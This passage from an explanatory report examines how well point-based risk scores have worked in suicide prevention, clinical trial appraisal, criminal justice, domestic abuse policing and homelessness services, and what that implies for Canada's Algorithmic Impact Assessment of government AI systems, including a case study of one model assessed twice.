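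Steeg, Quinlivan and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide*, tested it on 4,000 hospital visits for self-harm in Manchester, Oxford, Bristol and Derby. They calculated each patient's score from hospital records and counted cases of repeat self-harm and suicide in the next six months.

| Tier | Visits | Followed by repeat self-harm | Followed by suicide |
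|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,810 | 781 (28%) | 12 |
| Moderate | 893 | 251 (28%) | 4 |
| High | 297 | 101 (34%) | 2 |

The low and moderate tiers had the same rate of repeat self-harm, and the AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Two-thirds of the people who died by suicide had been in the low tier. A modified version of the scale, with heavier weights on four items, had an AUC of 0.49 and put 15 of the 18 deaths in the low tier and none in the high one.

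The study probably understates the scale's accuracy a little. Only 2% of the records had all ten items, so the researchers had to estimate the missing ones, and they calculated the AUC from the tiers instead of the total scores. Eighteen deaths are also too few for a precise estimate. But the result for repeat self-harm comes from 1,133 repeat episodes, and better records would have to change it a great deal to make the tiers useful.

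Two other scales in the study had AUCs of 0.71. Each has four questions, and a single "yes" puts the patient above low risk. One of them, the Manchester Self-Harm Rule, caught 98% of the repeat episodes, but only because it flagged 89% of all visits. Any rule that sets the tier by the highest item has this weakness.

Researchers can compare such rules by their net benefit, which counts the patients a rule correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. Suppose a hospital would accept four unnecessary follow-ups to reach one patient who would otherwise harm themselves again. Each false alarm then costs a quarter of a correct flag:

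net benefit = correct flags per 100 visits − (false alarms per 100 visits) / 4

Following up every patient gives 28.3 − 71.7/4 = 10.4. The Manchester rule gives 27.8 − 60.8/4 = 12.6, which is slightly better. Following up only the patients SAD PERSONS puts in the moderate or high tier gives 8.8 − 21.0/4 = 3.6. The hospital would do much better following up everyone than using SAD PERSONS.

These scales seem to be an exception to the rule that formulas match or beat experts. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarises a 2017 study in which most scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse. *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items* suggests that the items were weak predictors of repeat self-harm in these patients, so changing their weights could not help much. The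 researchers tested the items one by one and built a new scale from the best of them, but it still did not beat clinicians' or patients' estimates.

Suicide is also rare, which limits how well any scale can predict it. In the English study, about 0.45% of visits were followed by suicide within six months. Even a scale that correctly flagged 90% of those visits and correctly cleared 90% of the others would be wrong about roughly 24 of every 25 visits it flagged.

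NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, rejected these scales in September 2022. Its guideline *Self-harm* (2024) tells staff not to use scales to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. It also tells them not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk for either purpose. Instead, it recommends asking what each person needs and how to keep them safe.

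NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) gives the reasons. The committee knew that the scales predicted poorly and feared that hospitals would withhold care from people with low scores. Some members had seen services refuse treatments to anyone not labelled high risk. They also worried that putting patients in risk tiers makes their risk look fixed when it can change quickly. But the review found no studies comparing patients assessed with a scale to patients assessed without one. The two studies it included compared different kinds of staff, so the committee relied mostly on its own experience.

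Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, criticised NICE for drawing firm conclusions from so little evidence. They argued that the review should have considered the many studies of how well models predict, and that nobody has tested whether scales lead to more refusals of care than ordinary practice does. They also objected that NHS England extended the advice to all mental health practitioners in 2025 without a new review. Fazel helped develop some of the newer models, as the article discloses, but he and Seyedsalehi do not want hospitals to adopt such models until researchers have tested them on new patients and measured their effect on care.

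The evidence against SAD PERSONS is strong, but the case against all point scores is weaker. NICE's worry about withheld care is relevant to AI because a system rated Level I, the lowest AIA level, gets no peer review. A form that sorted systems as badly as SAD PERSONS sorts patients would leave most of the harmful ones without that review.

### Twenty-five scales for the same trials

Point scores have also failed at judging research. Reviewers who combine the results of several clinical trials want to give less weight to badly run ones, and many used checklists that added up points for quality. In 1999, Peter Jüni and colleagues published a test of 25 such checklists in the medical journal *JAMA*. They used each checklist to score the same 17 trials, which compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery.

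For each scale, they divided the trials into high and low quality and calculated the relative risk of clots in each group of trials. A relative risk below 1 means that patients on the newer form of heparin had fewer clots.

| Number of scales | What the high-quality trials showed | What the low-quality trials showed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Newer drug not significantly better | Newer drug better |
| 7 | Newer drug better | Newer drug not significantly better |
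| 12 | Similar to the low-quality trials | Similar to the high-quality trials |

The relative risk in the high-quality trials ranged from 0.63 to 0.90, depending on the scale used to rate trial quality. The choice of scale could therefore determine whether a reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials found the newer drug clearly better or hardly better.

The total scores had no significant relationship with the trials' results. Jüni and colleagues then looked at three aspects of trial conduct separately and found that one mattered. When the staff who checked for clots knew which drug a patient had received, the trials exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average. The estimate is uncertain, with a range from 1% to 57%, and comes from only 17 trials. But it suggests that a total score can hide the effect of an item that matters by combining it with items that don't.

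Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, also discourages point scores, and its handbook describes scales with a summary score as "emphatically discouraged". In 2005 a Cochrane workshop agreed on principles for a new tool to assess bias in trials, and the first was "Do not use quality scales". *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials* argues against scales because they mix how well researchers reported a trial with how well they ran it, and because their weights are hard to justify. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* (2008) found that 41 of the 50 Cochrane groups it covered advised reviewers to judge each component separately, while nine still recommended a scale.

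The AIA has both faults, because it awards safeguard points for documented procedures and its designers have published no evidence for the weights. Dawes defended adding up items without an outcome to check them against, as in Denver's choice of police bullets, but the policymakers there had agreed on three things that mattered. The designers of the trial scales had not agreed on what to count, so their scales gave conflicting totals.

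### What separates the scores that work

| Score | What it should predict | Where the points came from | Result on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham-type heart scores | Heart disease and related illness | A model of thousands of patients | Rank patients fairly well, often need local adjustment |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | Stroke | Known risk factors with simple weights | Ranks patients modestly, with rates that differ between groups |
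| SAD PERSONS | Repeat self-harm or suicide | Known risk factors, 1 point each | No better than guessing |
| Trial-quality scales | No agreed outcome | Their designers' judgment | Different scales support opposite conclusions |
| AIA | No agreed outcome | Officials' judgment | No published test |

Researchers can find out that a score is bad if it is meant to predict an outcome they can count. Hospitals record repeat visits and deaths, so Steeg and colleagues could show that SAD PERSONS performed poorly. Reviewers have no comparable event to show that a trial was badly run, so people could go on using conflicting quality scales for years.

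The size of the cohort also matters, but the number of events matters more than the number of people. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Cardiovascular Disease Prediction Models* combines 58 studies of heart scores, including a Dutch one with 155,013 participants and 6,966 first events. The English self-harm study had 4,000 visits but only 18 suicides, so it could test predictions of repeat self-harm much better than predictions of suicide.

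CHA2DS2-VASc and SAD PERSONS both assigned simple weights to familiar risk factors, and it took external testing to show that only CHA2DS2-VASc worked. Later updates improved the scores that passed testing, or at least made their limits clearer. Canada has often updated its Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), but without data on outcomes, officials can't tell whether a new version classifies systems better than the old one.

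Medicine's best scores are also not typical of the field. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which revises a tool for appraising prediction models, notes that researchers published 381 models for COVID-19 prognosis in the first 15 months of the pandemic. Reviews over two decades had found most published health prediction models to be of poor quality, including those that used AI.

### Putting the AIA through a medical appraisal

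PROBAST+AI has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. They cover the people and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. An assessor answers each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", then rates each area as low, high or unclear concern. As in Cochrane's approach, the assessor does not add up points, and a single "no" does not automatically make an area high concern. The ratings depend on the assessor's judgment, so two assessors can rate the same model differently.

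Moons and colleagues designed the tool for healthcare, and the AIA doesn't produce a probability, but most of the tool's questions still make sense for a form that determines how much scrutiny a system gets.

| What PROBAST+AI asks | Likely answer for the AIA |
|---|---|
| Did the designers use suitable data on representative cases? | No, they set the weights by judgment |
| Did everyone define and assess the predictors in the same way? | Probably not, since the wording is the same but each team rates its own system |
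| Did assessors record the predictors without knowing the outcome? | Yes, if the team finished the form before launch |
| Are the predictors available when people need the score? | Yes, mostly |
| Did the designers define a suitable outcome and measure it in the same way for all cases? | No |
| Was the sample large enough? | No, with 22 published assessments in 2024 |
| Did the designers deal with overfitting? | Not applicable, because they fitted no weights |
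| Did anyone test ranking, calibration and net benefit? | No published test |

An assessor would probably rate the data, the outcome and the analysis as high concern. The predictors are harder to rate because the AIA's wording is public and the same for every department, but each team has a stake in its own answers.

The two "yes" answers count in the AIA's favour. A team that finishes the form before launch can't let later failures influence its answers, which is what researchers want from a cohort. If departments kept the records of complaints and overruled cases that the Directive's fourth review proposed, the existing forms would provide the first half of a validation study. Forms that departments published only after launch, as some did before the 2023 amendments, would be less useful because nobody could be sure that the answers were written beforehand.

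## How have point scores fared in criminal justice and social services?

In 1928 the American sociologist Ernest Burgess published a point score for parole. He studied 3,000 men released from three Illinois prisons and recorded 21 facts about each, such as his age, crime, sentence and earlier offences. Each favourable fact counted for one point. Among the 1,000 men from the prison at Joliet, 1.5% of those with 16 or more points violated their parole, compared with 76% of those with four or fewer.

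Those figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Burgess tested his table on the same men he had used to build it. But the table gave a parole board an observed rate of failure for each band of scores, which the AIA's levels still lack. Illinois soon hired sociologists to apply Burgess's method to every male prisoner who came before the parole board, according to Laune's *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability*.

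Other early researchers chose factors that would be unacceptable today. One sorted parolees into "social types" that included the hobo and the gangster, and most early models used race as a factor. A law review article, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026), discusses Burgess's work alongside eugenic theories of crime. An item can predict an outcome well and still be unacceptable in a public decision, so checklist questions can't be chosen for accuracy alone.

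### How well recidivism scores predict

Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals now use more than a hundred instruments to judge whether someone will offend. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) reviewed nine of the most common. It pooled 73 samples with 24,847 people in 13 countries, 23.7% of whom offended over an average of about four years. Instruments for predicting violence had a median AUC of 0.72, similar to that of many heart-disease scores.

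In the same research, 41% of the people whom violence instruments rated as moderate or high risk went on to commit a violent offence. The figure was 23% for instruments that predict sexual offences and 52% for those that predict any crime. In the typical violence study, 32% of all the people assessed offended, so a moderate or high rating raised the estimated chance of offending only from about one in three to two in five. A low rating was more informative, since 91% of the people rated low risk did not offend violently.

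As with the suicide scales, these percentages depend on how common the outcome is. The violence instruments rated 92% of the people who later offended as moderate or high risk, and 36% of those who did not as low risk. The table applies these two rates to 1,000 people from a typical violence study and to 1,000 from a hypothetical population in which 5% offend.

| | 32% offend | 5% offend |
|---|---|---|
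| Offenders with a moderate or high rating | 294 | 46 |
| Non-offenders with a moderate or high rating | 435 | 608 |
| Share of moderate and high ratings that come true | 40% | 7% |
| Offenders with a low rating | 26 | 4 |
| Non-offenders with a low rating | 245 | 342 |

If serious failures of government AI are as rare as the offences in the right-hand column, a checklist that worked as well as these instruments would still put mostly harmless systems in its upper tiers. That might be tolerable if the only consequence were an extra review. Detaining people is far more serious, and Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't support using the instruments as the sole basis for sentencing or release. They saw more promise in screening out people at low risk, although the instruments identified only about a third of the people who would not have offended.

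The 2012 review also complicates the case for adding up points. Some of the nine instruments turn a total into a probability, while others have a professional work through a fixed list of factors and then choose a risk level. Fazel and colleagues found that the formulas did no better than the structured judgments. Both kinds of instrument make the assessor answer the same questions about everyone, so this finding doesn't support unaided intuition. It suggests that the list of questions may provide much of the benefit, and that a trained reviewer who completed the AIA and then chose a level might do no worse than the total. However, the professionals in these studies often spent hours on each case, and few departments would spend that long on a chatbot.

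*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviews 36 validation studies of 11 instruments, covering 597,665 people. To avoid inflated results, it focuses on the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no author who had helped develop the instrument. AUCs in those studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, and from 0.58 to 0.69 for the most studied instrument, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised.

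Smaller studies and studies by an instrument's own developers tended to report higher AUCs. Developers had done the only validation studies of two of the 11 instruments, and the reviewers found no eligible studies of another two. The reviewers blame this partly on funding, since government agencies pay for most of the research and often commission the developers to do it. An evaluation of the AIA by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat itself would probably have the same bias.

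Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, and both concerned Static-99, an instrument for predicting sexual offences. In one of them, Static-99 predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. As Fazel and colleagues point out, a "high risk" label from most of the instruments could therefore mean a reoffending rate of 30% or 70%. They could not give an overall rate for people rated high risk. To get such rates for violence, Singh, Fazel and colleagues had earlier had to request unpublished numbers from many research teams for *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*.

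The reviewers judged 14 of the 16 large studies to have a high risk of bias, using the original version of the PROBAST appraisal tool. They acknowledge that this may be too harsh, because the tool was designed for medicine. Even so, a real and recurring problem was that researchers in the United States usually had access to only one state's records, so a person who moved away and offended elsewhere was counted as not having reoffended.

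### A points tool in front of judges

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the best-tested point score for decisions about people awaiting trial. It uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, its designers seem to have estimated the weights with a regression and rounded them to whole numbers, much as medical researchers do. The PSA produces separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each county or state uses its own table to turn these results into a bail recommendation, which judges are free to ignore.

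The PSA is scored the same way everywhere, so researchers can test it in different places. Advancing Pretrial, which publishes the tool, keeps a public list of studies that validate it or examine how courts use it. No such list exists for the AIA.

One of those tests took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly chose half of the first hearings after an arrest and gave the court commissioner the PSA and its recommendation. In the other half, the commissioner decided without them. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. People with a higher score for missing court missed it only slightly more often, and the scores for new crime and violent crime did little better.

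The PSA changed decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners released 45% without requiring money when they saw the score, compared with 58% when they didn't. But 28% of cases in the group with the PSA led to a new crime, against 27% in the group without it, a difference well within chance. There was also no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

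Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have sorted Dane County's arrestees too poorly to help, or bail may do little to change their behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would behave better under cash bail than without it. If so, even a perfect score could not have improved the results much, because the bail decisions it informed had little effect.

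*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed interim data on 1,891 cases from the same trial and found that commissioners who saw the PSA made about as many mistakes as those who didn't. Following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have produced more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than leaving the decision to the commissioner. In particular, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble. Without the PSA, commissioners decided differently from its recommendation in 30% of cases, and seeing it reduced the disagreement by only about 6 percentage points.

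The newest evidence comes from four Utah counties, where judges decide from paper files without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a trial with the same design. Judges there were harsher than the PSA, the reverse of the pattern in Dane County. They imposed cash bail in 82% of cases when they didn't see the PSA and in 76% when they did. Where the PSA recommended release without payment, judges still required money about 80% of the time when they didn't see it and 72% when they did.

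The Utah data also suggest that the PSA has some predictive value. Among people whom judges released without seeing the PSA, 9.8% of those it would have released were arrested or cited for a new offence within two years, compared with 17.4% of those for whom it advised conditions. The difference is large enough to suggest this even though these people, whom judges had already picked out as suitable for release, are not a random sample of arrestees.

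Whether the PSA improved Utah's decisions depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is weighted. Imai and colleagues calculated the results under many combinations of weights for new crimes, cash bail and detaining people who would have stayed out of trouble. Decisions made with the PSA were more often better when cash bail was weighted heavily. Under other weights, judges did as well or better alone, or there was no clear difference.

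Effects on judges can also fade. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied Travis County, Texas, which introduced risk assessment overnight. Releases without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, judges frequently ignore the recommendations, so the tools have done little to reduce cash bail or detention.

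Canada's impact levels are binding. Unlike judges, who can ignore a PSA recommendation, a department can't ignore Level II and skip the peer review. It also can't correct the level in the way the Dane County commissioners corrected the PSA. An error in the AIA's points therefore carries over to the safeguards, and the AIA has been tested far less than the PSA.

### Two checklists that agencies adopted first and tested later

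British police have used a form called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence) since 2009. An officer who attends a domestic abuse call asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether the abuser has ever used a weapon, and grades the risk as standard, medium or high. High-risk victims get the most help, including a meeting of local agencies to plan their protection. The officer chooses the grade, so DASH is not a pure points score, but many areas also refer victims to this meeting if they answer "yes" to 14 or more questions.

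Emily Turner, Juanjo Medina and Gavin Brown tested the form in 2019, when most forces in England and Wales had been using it for years. They linked one large force's forms to its records of later abuse. The officers' grades identified the victims who would suffer further abuse only slightly better than guessing. Statistical models that combined the answers also predicted weakly. The problem was therefore partly the questions, or how officers asked them, and better weights could not have fixed it.

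The weak result may partly reflect the help given to victims with high grades. If that help prevents the next assault, the high grade looks like a false alarm in the records. Police records also miss abuse that victims never report. Neither problem explains why so many victims with lower grades suffered further violence, since those victims got less help.

In 2025 Jess Phillips, the minister responsible for tackling violence against women, told the BBC that DASH didn't work, but that services would have to keep using it until she could replace it. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for officers, had already developed a shorter form for those who answer emergency calls. It asks how often each kind of abuse happens, whereas DASH mostly asks whether it has ever happened. The AIA's yes-or-no questions about safeguards have the same weakness as DASH's.

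Homelessness services in the United States had a similar experience. Federal rules required communities to assess homeless people in a standard way before offering them scarce housing, and many adopted a free questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). In its second version, a single adult could score up to 17 points. Those with 0 to 3 points got no housing programme, those with 4 to 7 could get short-term help with rent, and those with 8 or more could get long-term housing with support services.

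In 2018 Molly Brown and colleagues published a study of nearly 1,500 people in one Midwestern county who had answered the questionnaire. People's scores changed too much when they answered it again or when a different interviewer asked the questions. The total score was also a weak predictor of who would return to homelessness services, and the type of housing a person received predicted this better.

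Housing complicates this test, as police protection does the test of DASH. People with high scores were supposed to get the most support, which should have kept some of them from returning. But inconsistent answers are a problem regardless, because a one-point change near a cut-off could decide whether somebody was considered for a permanent home. Another analysis, in 2019, found that people of colour tended to score lower than white people and so were less likely to qualify for supportive housing.

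OrgCode, the consultancy that had helped create the VI-SPDAT, announced in December 2020 that it would stop developing the tool and phase out support for it. By then, communities across the country had built their waiting lists around it. Both checklists spread because agencies needed a uniform procedure quickly, and researchers could only show their weaknesses after thousands of people had been scored. Replacing the checklists then meant changing the services that used them too, which is a good argument for testing the AIA's cut-offs before more governments copy them.

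### One score, two groups, different error rates

A score can correspond to the same risk in every group and still have different error rates for different groups. Suppose a perfectly calibrated instrument has two tiers, and in both group A and group B, 60% of people in the high tier and 20% in the low tier go on to offend. Group A has more people with the risk factors, so half of its members are in the high tier, compared with a fifth of group B.

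| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| High tier, offend | 30 | 12 |
| High tier, do not offend | 20 | 8 |
| Low tier, offend | 10 | 16 |
| Low tier, do not offend | 40 | 64 |
| Share of the group that offends | 40% | 28% |
| Non-offenders wrongly in the high tier | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| Offenders wrongly in the low tier | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

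People who don't offend are three times as likely to get the high rating in group A as in group B, while offenders in group B are more than twice as likely as those in group A to get a lower rating. The scoring was fair in the sense that the same facts got the same points in both groups. The difference comes from the base rate, which is how common offending is in each group.

The connection is exact. If *p* is the base rate, PPV the share of people in the high tier who offend, FNR the share of offenders in the low tier and FPR the share of non-offenders in the high tier, then

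FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

When two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their FPR and FNR cannot both be equal unless the instrument makes no mistakes. The formula gives an FPR of 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.33 for group A and 0.389 × 0.667 × 0.429 = 0.11 for group B.

This arithmetic lay behind the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements could be true. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most validation studies check only the kind of fairness the company claimed. In a review of 11 studies of pretrial instruments, accuracy was generally similar across racial groups, though three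 studies reported lower accuracy for defendants of colour. The review suggests that error rates might have given a different picture.

A government that used one set of tiers for AI systems in every sector would have the same problem. For example, group A could be 100 systems that decide on benefits and group B 100 systems that issue licences, with "offend" meaning that a system seriously harms its clients. Even if Level III meant exactly the same risk in both sectors, 57% of the harmful licensing systems would fall below it, compared with 25% of the harmful benefit systems. A third of the harmless benefit systems would go through the stricter checks, compared with a ninth of the harmless licensing systems.

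Although software has no right to equal treatment, its clients do. If a system harmed them, licence applicants would be less likely than benefit claimants to find that anyone had reviewed it. The government could lower the cut-off for licensing until it missed the same share of harmful systems in each sector. But a Level III licensing system would then be less dangerous on average than a Level III benefit system, and the licensing department could reasonably complain. Officials have to choose which inequality to accept, and they need to know the rate of harm in each sector to choose sensibly.

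The AIA may not meet even the example's generous starting assumption. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that an instrument that leaves out sex can overestimate the risk that women will reoffend, because the same record can indicate a lower risk for a woman than for a man. A checklist that leaves out an AI system's sector could misjudge risk in the same way.

### What carries over to AI systems

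Recidivism researchers have far more cases to study than researchers testing AI risk scores. Courts process thousands of similar cases a year, and most outcomes are known within a few years. Fazel and colleagues cite a guideline that any test of an existing score should include at least 100 cases in which the outcome occurred. If one AI system in ten had a serious incident each year, a government would need about 1,000 systems to reach 100 incidents in a year. Even a dozen governments with programmes the size of Canada's would have fewer than 1,000 systems between them.

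People are also easier to compare than AI systems. The PSA's age and criminal-history questions apply to anyone who has been arrested, and clerks can take the answers from official records. A benefits model, a translation tool and a border camera have little in common, and their descriptions come from the teams that built them. Researchers might learn more by comparing systems of one type, such as benefit-fraud models in different countries, although that would shrink the samples again.

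Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime because it depends on where the police look, and counts of AI incidents will have the same flaw. Clients of a Level II system receive a notice and individual reasons for a refusal, so they are more likely to complain than clients of a Level I system with the same error rate. Counting complaints would therefore make the AIA look more accurate than it is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes that depend less on enforcement, such as missing a court date. For AI, the closest equivalent might be an audit that rechecks a random sample of decisions from every system, whatever its level.

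Extra scrutiny for AI systems in a higher risk tier may do more good than bail did in Dane County, where bail seems to have influenced about one person in 20. Unlike a defendant, an AI system can be changed by its owners, so a reviewer who finds a biased variable in a benefits model can have it removed before anybody loses money.

That possibility also changes what a tier should measure. Imai and colleagues distinguish people whom cash bail would keep from offending, people who would offend regardless, and people who would never offend. A risk score groups the first two together, although bail prevents offences only in the first. An AI checklist could make the same mistake by sending reviewers to the most dangerous systems instead of those where review would prevent the most harm. For example, software that a department rents and cannot alter may score highly, but a reviewer may be able to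 do little except advise against using it. A system that the department built itself may score lower and be easy to improve.

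## Would two assessors put the same AI system in the same tier?

Nobody appears to have published a study in which separate assessors rated the same system using the AIA or any other scored AI checklist. The AIA's kappa is therefore unknown, and so is how much inconsistent scoring limits its levels' ability to predict harm.

Two projects could have measured how often assessors agree, but neither did. Corriveau's 2018 plan to run many real cases through the form could have included two scorers for each case. In a 2023 classroom study, Johnson and Heidari had students fill in the Canadian form for an imagined product, but they analysed the students' opinions of the exercise, not the agreement between their scores. Deshaies, the Treasury Board official, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but were not all equally good. We can't tell from his comment how often a different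 team would have reached a different level.

### One project, assessed twice

The closest case to a repeat assessment is the Employment Insurance model that scored 30 points and was placed at Level I. Employment and Social Development Canada had earlier assessed it using version 0.9.1 of the form, giving it 27 points but placing it higher, at Level II. The Open Government Portal dates the two releases to 28 June 2023 and 16 April 2024.

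The two forms almost certainly describe the same project, although they give it different titles. Both describe the same three-way sorting of old benefit recalculations and report 90% accuracy on the "no change" claims. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog* (2023) reports that the model completed more than 40,000 claims in July 2023 and that the project continues under the name on the 2024 page.

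The department changed how it used the model. In 2023 it ran the model once, on claims from before March 2020. By 2024, according to the Government of Canada's project page, the programme would keep using and testing it in the coming years. The department may also have retrained it. The 2024 assessment therefore covers a similar model doing the same job for longer, which doesn't obviously justify a lower level.

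The lower level, Level I, didn't require peer review. The 2023 project went through peer review, as Level II requires. The 2024 page names the offices and unions that the department consulted but no peer reviewer.

The same senior analyst filled in both forms, so comparing them can't show how closely two assessors agree. The comparison is closer to a test of whether one assessor gives the same answers twice, which is usually easier to pass.

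### New form or new answers?

By a count of the two forms, 27 scored risk questions appear in both with practically the same wording. The analyst answered 25 of them the same way, which is 93% agreement. The two changed answers and a few changed questions account for the whole difference in points:

| What changed between 2023 and 2024 | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation: "yes", then "no" | −3 |
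| Connection to other IT systems: "no", then "yes" | +4 |
| New question on the consequence of not deploying the system | +2 |
| New rating for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | +1 |
| Rewritten question on automation: "replaces a human decision" (3 points), then "partial automation" (2 points) | −1 |
| Total | +3 |

The maximum score also rose, to 126 points. If the older form used the same percentage bands, 27 points would reach Level II only with a maximum below 108.

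To separate the effect of the form from the effect of the answers, each set of answers can be scored on each version.

| | Version 0.9.1 | Version 0.10.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 answers | 27 points, Level II | 29 points (23%), Level I |
| 2024 answers | 28 points, Level II | 30 points (24%), Level I |

The totals of 29 and 28 are estimates. The 29 uses the 2024 answers for questions that were new or rewritten. The 28 is based on the assumption that the analyst would still have said that the model replaced a human decision. Without that answer, the total would be 25, and the level would depend on the exact maximum score.

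On these estimates, the level drops whenever the form's version changes and stays the same when only the answers change, so the project moved to Level I because of the new form, not the analyst.

If the analyst had again answered "yes" to the question about public scrutiny in 2024 and changed nothing else, the total would have been 33 points, or 26%, and the project would have stayed at Level II. The same person's change of answer to one yes-or-no question within a year was enough to decide whether an outside expert looked at the model.

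Both answers may have changed because the circumstances did. A system that runs regularly is more likely to need a connection to other systems than one that runs once, and scrutiny of the benefit programme may have eased after the pandemic. The form has no box for explaining either answer, so a reader can't tell whether the facts changed or only the assessor's judgement of them.

In the 2024 form, the new answer about IT systems contradicts the one about working in a closed system. The two answers matched in 2023, so the analyst seems to have updated one and overlooked the other. Correcting either would have left the project at Level I, but the Treasury Board's software could easily flag contradictory answers before a department publishes its form.

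The form also contains a contradiction that appears in both years, when the algorithm is described as easy to explain but the system as unable to give reasons. Comparing the two forms would not reveal it, because a consistent assessor repeats the same mistake.

It is hard to say which level was right. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes decisions with little to no impact as reversible and brief, and the analyst chose "reversible" and "brief" both times, which favours Level I. But the 2023 form included an estimate that a claimant would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900 if the model wrongly closed a claim that deserved a higher benefit. The 2024 form leaves those amounts out. The analyst rated the economic impact as "little to no" in both years.

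Another assessor might think $900 is a moderate loss for someone who has been out of work, and that an underpayment isn't really reversible if the claimant never learns of it. On the 2024 form, choosing "moderate" instead of the mildest answer on three questions would have added 3 points, enough for Level II.

### Agreement on simpler classifications

People may still disagree when they choose a level directly, without a points total. Aiken (2021) tested this in *Classifying AI Systems*, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In her study, 361 Americans recruited online classified short descriptions of real AI systems, including a missile defence system, a credit-scoring program and a tool that predicts drug interactions. They made 1,831 classifications using four frameworks.

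Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level. With the best of the three shorter frameworks, people classified a system's impact consistently for five of eight systems. They classified autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person, consistently for only two.

Even 65% is a low bar. If 65% of people pick one of three levels and the rest split evenly between the other two, two people picked at random will agree only 48% of the time. If the rest all pick the same level, the two will agree 55% of the time.

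People agreed more when they had a summary table of the levels, and they classified autonomy better when the levels were "action", "decision" and "perception" than when they were "high", "medium", "low" and "none". The AIA's impact ratings, from "little to no" to "very high", are closer to the vaguer labels. Agreement did not guarantee accuracy, however. About 76% of people using the longest framework gave the drug tool medium autonomy, but experts had rated it low.

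The participants had only a short description to work from, while an AIA team knows its own system. Aiken also sent the survey to government officials, who would have been a better comparison, but only 11 replied and she did not report their results.

People who know their systems can still have trouble with the questions. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, asked 78 employees of a large industrial company to classify AI systems under the EU AI Act with an online decision tree. Eleven worked while the researchers watched, and the other 67 worked alone. Among those who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of the 21 named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside body to check the system.

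The observed sessions show how people with the same facts can disagree. On the question about banned uses, several participants thought about how somebody might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended purpose, and this often led them to the wrong class. The term "safety component" was also hard to apply. The EU's machinery rules define it differently from the AI Act, so somebody who knows those rules could misread the question. Participants brought their own systems, so the study could not measure how often two people would choose the same class.

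Training and clear definitions can produce good agreement, at least on a narrower task. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) had four raters sort 87 requirements of the EU AI Act by whether each one addressed a risk specific to AI, a management process or a document. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.69. Agreement was highest on documents (0.73) and lowest on AI risks (0.61), the category that needed the most judgment. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83.

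The raters had advantages that departments lack. They came from the same institution and had similar backgrounds. They practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, revising their instructions until they agreed well enough, then included those 21 in the final count. They were also sorting sentences in a law, which vary less than AI systems such as border cameras and payroll assistants. A kappa of 0.69 is a reasonable target for trained AIA assessors, but it isn't an estimate of how well they agree now.

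### Assessors who work for one side

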